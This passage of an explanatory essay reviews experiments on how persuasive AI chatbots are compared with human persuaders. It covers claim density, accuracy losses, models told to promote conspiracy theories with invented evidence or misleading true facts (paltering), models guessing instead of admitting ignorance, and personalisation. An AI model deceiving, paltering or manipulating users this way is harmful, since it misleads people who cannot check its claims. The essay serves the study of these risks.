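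That average covers very different experiments. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are several generations old, and seven gave participants a single written message with no chance to reply. About three quarters of the spread in the results came from real differences between the experiments and the rest from chance. When Hölbling and colleagues put model, format and subject into one regression, the models' advantage over people was about half a standard deviation larger in live conversation than in single messages. But a regression with five coefficients and 12 data points could easily overfit, so this result is at most suggestive.

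One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), already pointed to an advantage for AI. People answered ten two-choice quiz questions while a chat partner argued for one of the answers. The partner was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the quiz-takers did not know which. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz-taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz-takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when the persuader argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. It may have been smaller for right answers partly because people working alone already got 70% right, which left less room to improve.

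Claude's lead began at about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' success rate held steady. After quiz-takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Catching a human persuader arguing for a wrong answer made no such difference. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that Liu and colleagues tried in a follow-up, had no significant overall lead over the humans. So people can learn to discount a model within ten questions, at least on subjects they know well enough to catch its mistakes, but the employee with the severance letter doesn't know employment law that well.

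### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Another of the seven studies, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), compared chatbots with political campaign material. The researchers first tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against a three-minute video in which a teacher explains why undocumented students should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Support for the policy rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale after the chat and by 0.35 after the video. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. They then tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet against ordinary 30- to 60-second advertisements, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive.

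Three members of that team repeated the comparison in August 2025 with four newer models, and this time the models were more persuasive than the advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that the share of participants who supported the lower fees rose by 20.3 percentage points after a chat and by 13.5 after an advertisement. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

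The evidence is weaker for the experiment's second issue, the minimum wage, because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers therefore used the advertisement's effect from their earlier study and reweighted it to match the new sample, which reduced it from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. A further experiment in November 2025 compared newer models with each other but had no human comparison. The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (18.7 points) and smallest for Grok 4 (11.8), with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between.

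Comparing a chatbot with an advertisement helps a campaign manager decide how to spend a budget, but it is less useful for judging an adviser. The typical chat in the August experiment ran to seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, while an advertisement lasts a minute at most and cannot answer an objection. Testing whether AI has a persuasive advantage in the sense used here requires comparing it with a human persuader in the same kind of conversation.

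### Experts in the same chat window

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three had the same design as the severance example, with positions on British policy and an active control in which an AI chatted about something unrelated to politics. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

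The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with instructions to persuade by supplying information. The humans ranged from ordinary survey participants to world championship debaters. The experts competed for bonuses of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruits from the survey platform Prolific | 8.2 pp |
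| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, which was also their practice | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | About five practice conversations each, or an hour and a half, with real participants | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations behind them; £140 an hour and the issues a week in advance | 5.9 pp |

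Canvassers moved people 6.9 points more than the control conversation did. AI moved people 5.9 points more than the canvassers did, so its effect was nearly twice theirs. In the first two experiments, AI's own effect averaged 13.9 points.

The expert groups were more persuasive than random laypeople, but people within each group differed surprisingly little. After allowing for chance, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the typical spread between persuaders in the same group was about 0.7 points. An unusually gifted debater would therefore have been only a point or two above the debaters' average, and no individual human did better than AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and AI's lead over them was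 6.0 points.

Uneven dropout could have exaggerated the AI's lead. In the first two experiments, more people dropped out of the human conversations than the AI ones, which matters if the dropouts were the people AI would have failed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and AI was still more persuasive. Tiredness does not seem to explain the lead either, because human persuaders who held several conversations in a row did not get worse.

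### Slowing the AI down

Before the second experiment, the debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. This was their first feedback on how persuasive they were. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table pools the AI's results across experiments.) Coaching may have helped a little, but the two figures come from different experiments, and other things may have changed between them.

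Restricting the AI's speed and message length achieved what coaching could not. The unrestricted AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The second experiment therefore included an AI limited to the debaters' pace and length.

Matching the pace was easy, because the software could simply hold each reply back. Matching the length was harder because models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers corrected the limit every day. If E is the average length they were aiming for, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed, the next day's limit was:

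(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose the target average is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations. The new limit is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. If the model averages that over the second half, the overall average will be 51. In practice the models averaged 55 words, close enough to the coached debaters' 59.

The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0.

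This experiment is the best evidence on where AI's advantage comes from, because it randomly assigned people to talk to the constrained version. It does not separate the effect of length from that of speed, since the restriction changed both. It does suggest that the models were not using some subtler technique that also works in short messages, because then they should still have beaten a debater when limited to 55 words at a human pace.

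Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words mattered because they contained more factual claims. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements a persuader made in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variance in average persuasive effect. The pattern held among the human groups alone, so people also seem to be more persuasive when they make more claims. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero.

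Participants' ratings fit this account. People who talked to the constrained AI rated it about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment fell only about half as far, and they found it more human.

The 89% figure describes 13 group averages, in which individual differences cancel out, so it is much less informative about how any one person will respond to any one conversation. The number of claims was also not randomly assigned, so something correlated with it could be responsible for part of the apparent effect.

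Other experiments suggest that adding statistics does not always make a model more persuasive. When Chen, Kalla and Le instructed models to rely on information, Claude and Grok became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had a model rate how prominent each of ten strategies was in 4,790 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. Heavy use of named sources and numbers had no association with persuasion, while suggesting a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest. However, the ratings do not count individual claims, and a model may suggest an action mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

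The studies also disagree about whether confident wording helps explain AI's lead. Liu and colleagues attributed part of Claude's lead in the quiz to words that express extreme confidence, such as "completely" and "totally". In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for them left its lead intact. Confident wording may matter more in a quick exchange about a trivia question, where people have little else to go on.

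### Is it good news that facts persuade?

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, finds this kind of result reassuring. *Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) discusses two earlier experiments in which facts and evidence were also the most effective strategy. He argues that models have no magic words and persuade as anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments. Personal tailoring had only a small effect. He expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable, and the quiz-takers who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer did begin to lose trust in it.

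If Stafford is right, AI's lead might even meet the condition that people are persuaded by reasons. That depends on why more claims persuade more, which Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases the listener is responding to reasons. But people may also take a large number of claims, such as 37, as a sign that the case must be strong, without weighing any of them. Stafford's view also assumes that the claims are mostly true or that listeners can spot the false ones.

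The employee could see any of these in the same long reply. Suppose the assistant gives her 20 points for negotiating, and the eighth is that her firm already pays two colleagues more. If that point changes her mind, the reply's length helped her because it left room for something she cared about. If she stops reading at the sixth point and concludes that anyone with so much to say must be right, she has deferred to the assistant.

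The chat interface may have widened the gap between AI and human persuaders. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. The precaution was sensible, but it limited how much people could write in an experiment where output turned out to matter most. A campaign worker who can paste in prepared paragraphs, or a solicitor who has an evening to write a two-page letter, would be at less of a disadvantage. The AI's measured lead applies to live typing and could be smaller where the human adviser has time to prepare.

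### From opinions to donations

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured donations, which cost participants money, unlike agreeing with a policy. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour plus prizes. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

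Compared with the control group, participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of their bonus, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 points more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence per person from a £1 bonus. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give something, and those who gave after talking to it gave more.

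The ratio of more than three to one is striking, but the stakes were tiny and the canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium. Canvassers usually work in person, where people find it harder to refuse than in a chat window. The result shows that AI's lead can extend to a small real action, but we can't infer much from it about whether an assistant could persuade someone to make a large gift, let alone give up a legal claim.

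Changes in people's opinions are also a poor guide to how they will act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, neither with a human comparison group, conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

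In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight strategies in the second experiment it was 0.18. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected, but other results also suggest that the link is weak. Relying on information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with how much their opinions changed, but not at all with whether they signed.

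The two effects also occurred in different people, with opinions changing mostly among those who had not supported the cause and the extra signatures coming mostly from those who already did. If this holds for personal advice, an assistant may have most influence over what the employee does when it encourages something she was already inclined to do. She might come to agree that workers should negotiate but still sign the release. Or, if she was already leaning towards signing, an assistant that offers to draft the acceptance email could lead her to sign without changing her beliefs. An experiment that measured only her opinion would not detect that influence.

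### What is left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from all four experiments. In the three that had measured opinions, 2,782 people rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |
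| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp |

By the follow-up, most of the effect had gone. The AI's remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the humans' was not. The effect on donations had also disappeared. When given a new £1 about four and a half months later, people who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share than those who had talked to a canvasser or to neither. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, which left more room for choices in the analysis, but this is a minor worry because the main result is simple.

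Any lasting effect counts against the idea that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the long AI replies had simply stopped participants from thinking of objections, AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'. Instead, it kept at least as large a share of its original size as the humans' did (14% against 5%). This weakly suggests that participants were weighing reasons, but the remaining effects are too small to support much of a conclusion.

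The fading matters a good deal for political opinions, because a voter may hear from the other side many times before an election. It is much less reassuring about advice. The employee has ten days to answer her firm. If a conversation moves her by 12.9 points today and she signs tomorrow, it won't help her that the effect would have faded by the following autumn. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, more than half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, well past her deadline. Decisions that people can revisit, such as how to save or exercise, leave more time for the influence to fade. But people who ask an assistant about such things every week may have the influence renewed each time, and none of these experiments tested repeated conversations.

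### From the contest to the advice

Participants in all of these contests were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs about £12 an hour. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes a reply from Stafford, who points out that 14 minutes of sincere engagement may be far more than most of us give to views we don't share. Paying a captive audience can also hide how few people would choose to take part. When Chen and colleagues (2025) advertised a conversation with a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who took part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (less than 1%) held a conversation in which they made at least two statements.

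This is a serious obstacle for a political campaign, but it hardly applies to an assistant that people consult by choice. Nobody has to pay the employee to spend 14 minutes on her severance letter, and she may well spend an hour. The paid setting does change how much people care, however. Participants had little to lose by shifting a few points on a policy question, whereas someone with four months of savings might scrutinise each argument more closely, or might be too anxious to.

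The medium also limits what the contests can show, because they all took place in text between strangers, and a machine's speed matters most in text. A talking assistant would need about two minutes to deliver 294 words at an ordinary speaking rate, rather than a second, and the listener would probably interrupt. If AI's lead depends on output, it should shrink in speech, but nobody has properly tested this prediction. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people, most of whom had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with the model GPT-4o on whether feminism has gone too far. When the model was instructed to hold a position, but not to persuade, opinions moved towards that position. AI can therefore influence opinions in speech too. The experiment had no human conversation partners, so it cannot show whether AI keeps its advantage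 over people in speech, and the paper describes the evidence comparing voice assistants with humans or with text as sparse.

A human adviser may also have strengths that the contests left out. A doctor who has treated a patient for years, or a friend who helped the employee find the job, starts with trust that a debater on a survey platform lacks. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows. The contests are a fairly good guide to how AI compares with a stranger on a helpline, but a poor guide to how it compares with a trusted family solicitor.

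The biggest difference from advice remains the AI's instructions. Because the AI was assigned a position, it failed several of the five conditions from the start. The researchers chose its goal, so the question did not depend on what the participant wanted. No objection could change its position, and participants did not know the position had been assigned. They had some freedom to refuse, since they could end the conversation after the second turn. The contests therefore measure how strongly AI can push people when it is set up to direct them, but not how often it pushes them otherwise.

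Some of what made AI persuasive in the contests is also present in ordinary advice. An assistant that is trying to help may answer a two-line question in a few seconds with several hundred words, which can include a dozen factual claims about severance law. Someone could misuse this capacity just by adding an instruction that the user cannot see. Even without one, if the reply favours signing, the employee faces the same imbalance as the participants did.

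## Checking information that the user cannot check

The employee receives a dozen claims about severance law in a few seconds, but checking them at three minutes each would take her over half an hour. At the same rate, checking the 37 or so claims that AI persuaders made in an average contest conversation would take nearly two hours. The more an adviser influences her through the amount of information it gives, the less of that influence she can check. Nothing stops her from checking, so she formally has the freedom that the fifth condition requires, but she will probably look up two or three claims and accept the rest.

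Users' inability to check claims would matter less if they could recognize false ones anyway. Researchers can test this by fact-checking a conversation and comparing the results with what the user believed afterwards.

### More persuasive, less accurate

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. An AI fact-checker with web access scored 466,769 of the models' claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true). On a sample of claims, its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

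The team mainly wanted to know what makes a model persuasive. Size helped a little, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 percentage points to its effect. Instructions could add more. The team tried eight, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible.

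Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The method that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. On open models, which anyone can download and retrain, this added an average of 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 points. On the leading commercial models, it added only 0.6 points.

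Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 pp | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 pp | −12.5 points |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 points |
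| Telling Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, to use made-up information | No clear change | −2.5 points |

The newer GPT-4o was also less accurate when instructed to supply facts. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Making a claim false does not seem to make it more persuasive. Telling Llama to make things up led it to produce more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims was not linked to persuasion after the team controlled for the total number of claims. A likely explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of the ones it has learned well and continues with ones it has learned badly. If so, an assistant that is not trying to persuade anyone could have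 the same problem whenever it writes a long answer.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, in the lenient sense that they scored above 50. But the errors add up when a conversation contains many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition, where conversations had 5.6 claims and 16% were inaccurate.

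These models date from May 2025 or earlier. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the imitation training improved accuracy without reducing persuasion. The two versions of GPT-4o are the most relevant comparison for everyday advice. OpenAI does not disclose how it trained them, so the reason for the difference is unknown. But an ordinary update can evidently make an assistant both more persuasive and less accurate, and a user cannot easily notice either change.

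### Errors that feel like learning

The contests between AI and expert human persuaders test more directly whether listeners notice false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked those conversations too, and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense of being lied to was 0.05, so the share of false claims accounted for about 0.25% (0.05 squared) of the variation in people's suspicions.

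The conversations varied in accuracy, so the low correlation did not arise because there was little to detect. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Participants also seem to have missed the errors, rather than spotting them and treating them as honest mistakes, which the question about lying would not have captured. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with changes of opinion. People who had noticed the errors would be unlikely to have counted them as learning.

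These are associations, because nobody randomly assigned true and false claims to conversations, but they are still evidence against Stafford's expectation that people will stop trusting unreliable models. The quiz-takers who grew warier of Claude could catch its errors because they already knew the right answers. In the contests, AI's lead over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

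### Arguing for conspiracy theories

An experimenter can also assign the conclusion at random and see whether true conclusions are easier to argue for. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Those who answered between 25 and 75 then talked with a model that argued either that the theory was true or that it was false. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the true conclusion.

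One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% sure after a conversation in which the standard version of GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence. Few participants changed their beliefs that much, but the average changes were large.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
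|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o without the accuracy instruction showed no clear difference between arguing for the theories and arguing against them. Gemini was more persuasive when arguing against them, while Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive when arguing for them. However, very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

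In the first two experiments, people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard the case against it did, but the two groups judged the model equally unbiased. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the model that argued against the theory received higher ratings, so the ratings are much weaker evidence than the changes in belief. Trust in AI did not help people tell truth from falsehood. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

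Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they also drafted a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the proportion who would post in favour of it by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that proportion by less than nine points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when their reputation is at stake. The employee's decision about the release is private, so she would not have that reason to be careful.

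### When every sentence is true

Telling GPT-4o to argue only with accurate claims cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds but hardly changed its success in arguing against them. Part of the drop came from the model making no real attempt to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points.

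When the model did follow its instructions, it kept 64% of its usual effect. It could do this because many true facts look suspicious out of context. A model can stress the odd details of an event, leave out the ordinary explanation and let the listener draw the conclusion. Misleading people with true statements in this way is called paltering. Even without the accuracy instruction, the most accurate quarter of conversations in favour of a theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

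Checking each statement does not expose paltering, which misleads people with true statements. Suppose the assistant tells the employee that lawsuits are slow, that they cost money and that many people regret bringing one. She could confirm each statement and still wrongly conclude that she must sign, because nobody told her she could ask for more. As with any hidden selection of facts, she cannot look up what was left out.

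GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth experiment, had the same permission to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and usually argued against it. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. A leading model can therefore resist an instruction to mislead. But the employee cannot see what instructions an assistant has received, and she would have to know a lot about the model to guess how it would respond to bad ones.

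Costello and colleagues also found that the change in belief was easy to reverse. After the conversation, participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails was 10% sure after the correction.

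So people do respond to a correction when they get one, but the conditions here were unusually favorable. The second model had the full transcript, including the first model's secret instructions, and the participants already knew that they had probably heard falsehoods. The employee will have no particular reason to ask a rival assistant to check her assistant's reply, and if she does, the rival will have the reply but not the instructions behind it.

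### People who use a chatbot to look things up

In all of these experiments, the model argued for one side. People who want to find something out seem to do fairly well with chatbots. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the UK how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated all the statements again.

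People believed the true statements more and the false ones less on the topics they had researched, and the gain was almost the same with either tool. Those with a chatbot finished in about 18 minutes instead of 20. The UK AI Security Institute, which employed most of the researchers, concluded that chatbots "left people better informed, not worse".

The finding that chatbots match search is imprecise. In the units of the team's statistical model, research with a search engine improved knowledge by 0.26, and chatbots added 0.02 to that, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The data are therefore consistent with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. Other experiments still support the general finding. In two US survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that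 people learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, and more than people who had neither. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that drew on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better than voters who had the guide in its usual digital form, and they were less overconfident.

In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to agree with whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned, which is harder to reconcile with the persuasion experiments.

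The participants' task may explain much of this. They had come to find out about a topic, and even a model with a slant had to answer their questions. Their beliefs about specific facts were also different from the opinions that models in the persuasion experiments tried to change. Someone can learn correct figures on immigration from a model that is also pushing a policy. The topics probably helped too, because climate change and COVID-19 are among the most written-about subjects in the world, and the right answers appear many times in a model's training data.

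Luettgau and colleagues point out that they studied one country, four issues and short sessions, with models that could not search the web. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the results, so the comparison with search is partly out of date.

These results are encouraging for the employee if she asks what a release is, but less so if she asks whether this release, under her state's law and with her length of service, gives up a claim worth more than eight weeks' pay. Far less has been written about that question, and how well she is advised depends heavily on what the assistant does when it does not know.

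### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a broad range of subjects and lets them say that they do not know. The firm then takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. It calls this share the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is a plainer name.

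According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the guessing rate in November was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's late October rates, published with its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Google had so far offered both Gemini models only to selected users.

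The rate can also change quickly between models from the same company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall intelligence index but guessed more often. Users therefore cannot assume that a newer or more capable model will guess less often when it doesn't have the answer.

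A guessing rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of answers are wrong, because it leaves out everything the model got right. If a is the share of questions that a model answers correctly and h is its guessing rate, the share of its answers that are wrong is:

(1 − a) × h / (a + (1 − a) × h)

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed around September, at 67%. Suppose four models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and differ only in how they handle the other 40.

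| Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Admissions of ignorance | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (as for GPT-6.2 Astra) | 24 | 16 | 28% |
| 50% (as for Claude Opus 5.5) | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| 11% (as for Gemini 4 Carbon) | 4 | 36 | 7% |
| 4% (as for Gemini 4 Argon) | 2 | 38 | 3% |

The real models differ in accuracy, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not rank them. The rates are also a poor estimate of how often assistants mislead people in practice, because the questions are hard and test what a model can recall. Everyday questions are often easier, and an assistant that searches the web can look up what it can't recall. The rates are more useful as a guide to what a model tends to do when a question is near the limit of what it knows, as the employee's question about her state's law may well be.

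She sees none of these numbers. Suppose she asks whether her state sets a minimum time for considering a release. If the assistant is guessing, it may give her a wrong number of days as clearly as it would give the right one if it knew. Unless she looked the answer up, she could tell that the assistant did not know only if it said so, and then she would know to ring the state labour office. The first model in the table would give her that warning on 16 of the 40 questions it could not answer, and the last model would on 38.

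Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed British adults just after the 2024 general election, and 87% of those who had used chatbots for political information thought the chatbots were accurate. They may have been right, since the models in the trials did inform people well. But the contest participants' impressions were almost unrelated to the accuracy of what they had heard, so high user ratings are weak evidence of whether a chatbot is accurate. Users might even think a model that often answers "I don't know" is less capable than one that always gives an answer, which would give its developer a commercial reason to let it guess.

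The employee's decision may depend on only one or two facts, such as whether the deadline is lawful or what her claim is worth, and she could confirm those with a phone call. But she has to pick them out of a dozen statements that all sound equally certain, and if she asks the assistant which ones matter most, she is relying on it again.

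## Testing what knowledge of the user adds

The employee's circumstances, such as her need for a good reference and her dread of a lawsuit, determine which of the dozen statements matter most to her. An assistant that knows these circumstances can point out that the wording of her reference may be worth more to her than another week's pay. It could also use them to find the argument she is least able to resist.

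Researchers use "personalisation" for three different things, and a result about one may not apply to the others. The simplest is a profile, a list of facts such as age, education and politics that someone adds to the model's instructions. The University of Oxford (2024) gave the example of a 28-year-old, non-religious, liberal woman with a degree and a 61-year-old, religious, conservative man who stopped at high school. A model given these profiles could send the two people very different messages about the same policy. With memory, the model draws on what the user said in earlier conversations. With inference, it works out things the user never stated, from the user's writing, reading or even heart rate. The employee's assistant has months of her messages, so it has memory and perhaps makes inferences. Most of the experiments on persuasion, however, have used profiles.

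### Six facts about an opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on profiles, which recruited 900 Americans to debate propositions such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?" A computer assigned each participant a side, regardless of their own views, and an opponent, who was either another participant or GPT-4. The two exchanged opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions in about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use these facts "astutely" to be more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

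People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who didn't have them. The 95% interval is wide, from 26.0% to 160.7%.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of those who debated an uninformed human ended up above some point on the agreement scale. Their odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Raising these odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to a probability of 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%. If the probability itself had grown by 81.2%, the share would have risen from 30% to 54%.

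The same arithmetic makes the other results easier to compare.

| Opponent | Change in odds (95% interval) | Share above the chosen point, if the baseline is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human without personal data | Baseline | 30% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (−42.2 to +23.0) | 27% (20 to 35) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (−16.2 to +77.3) | 34% (26 to 43) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% (+26.0 to +160.7) | 44% (35 to 53) |

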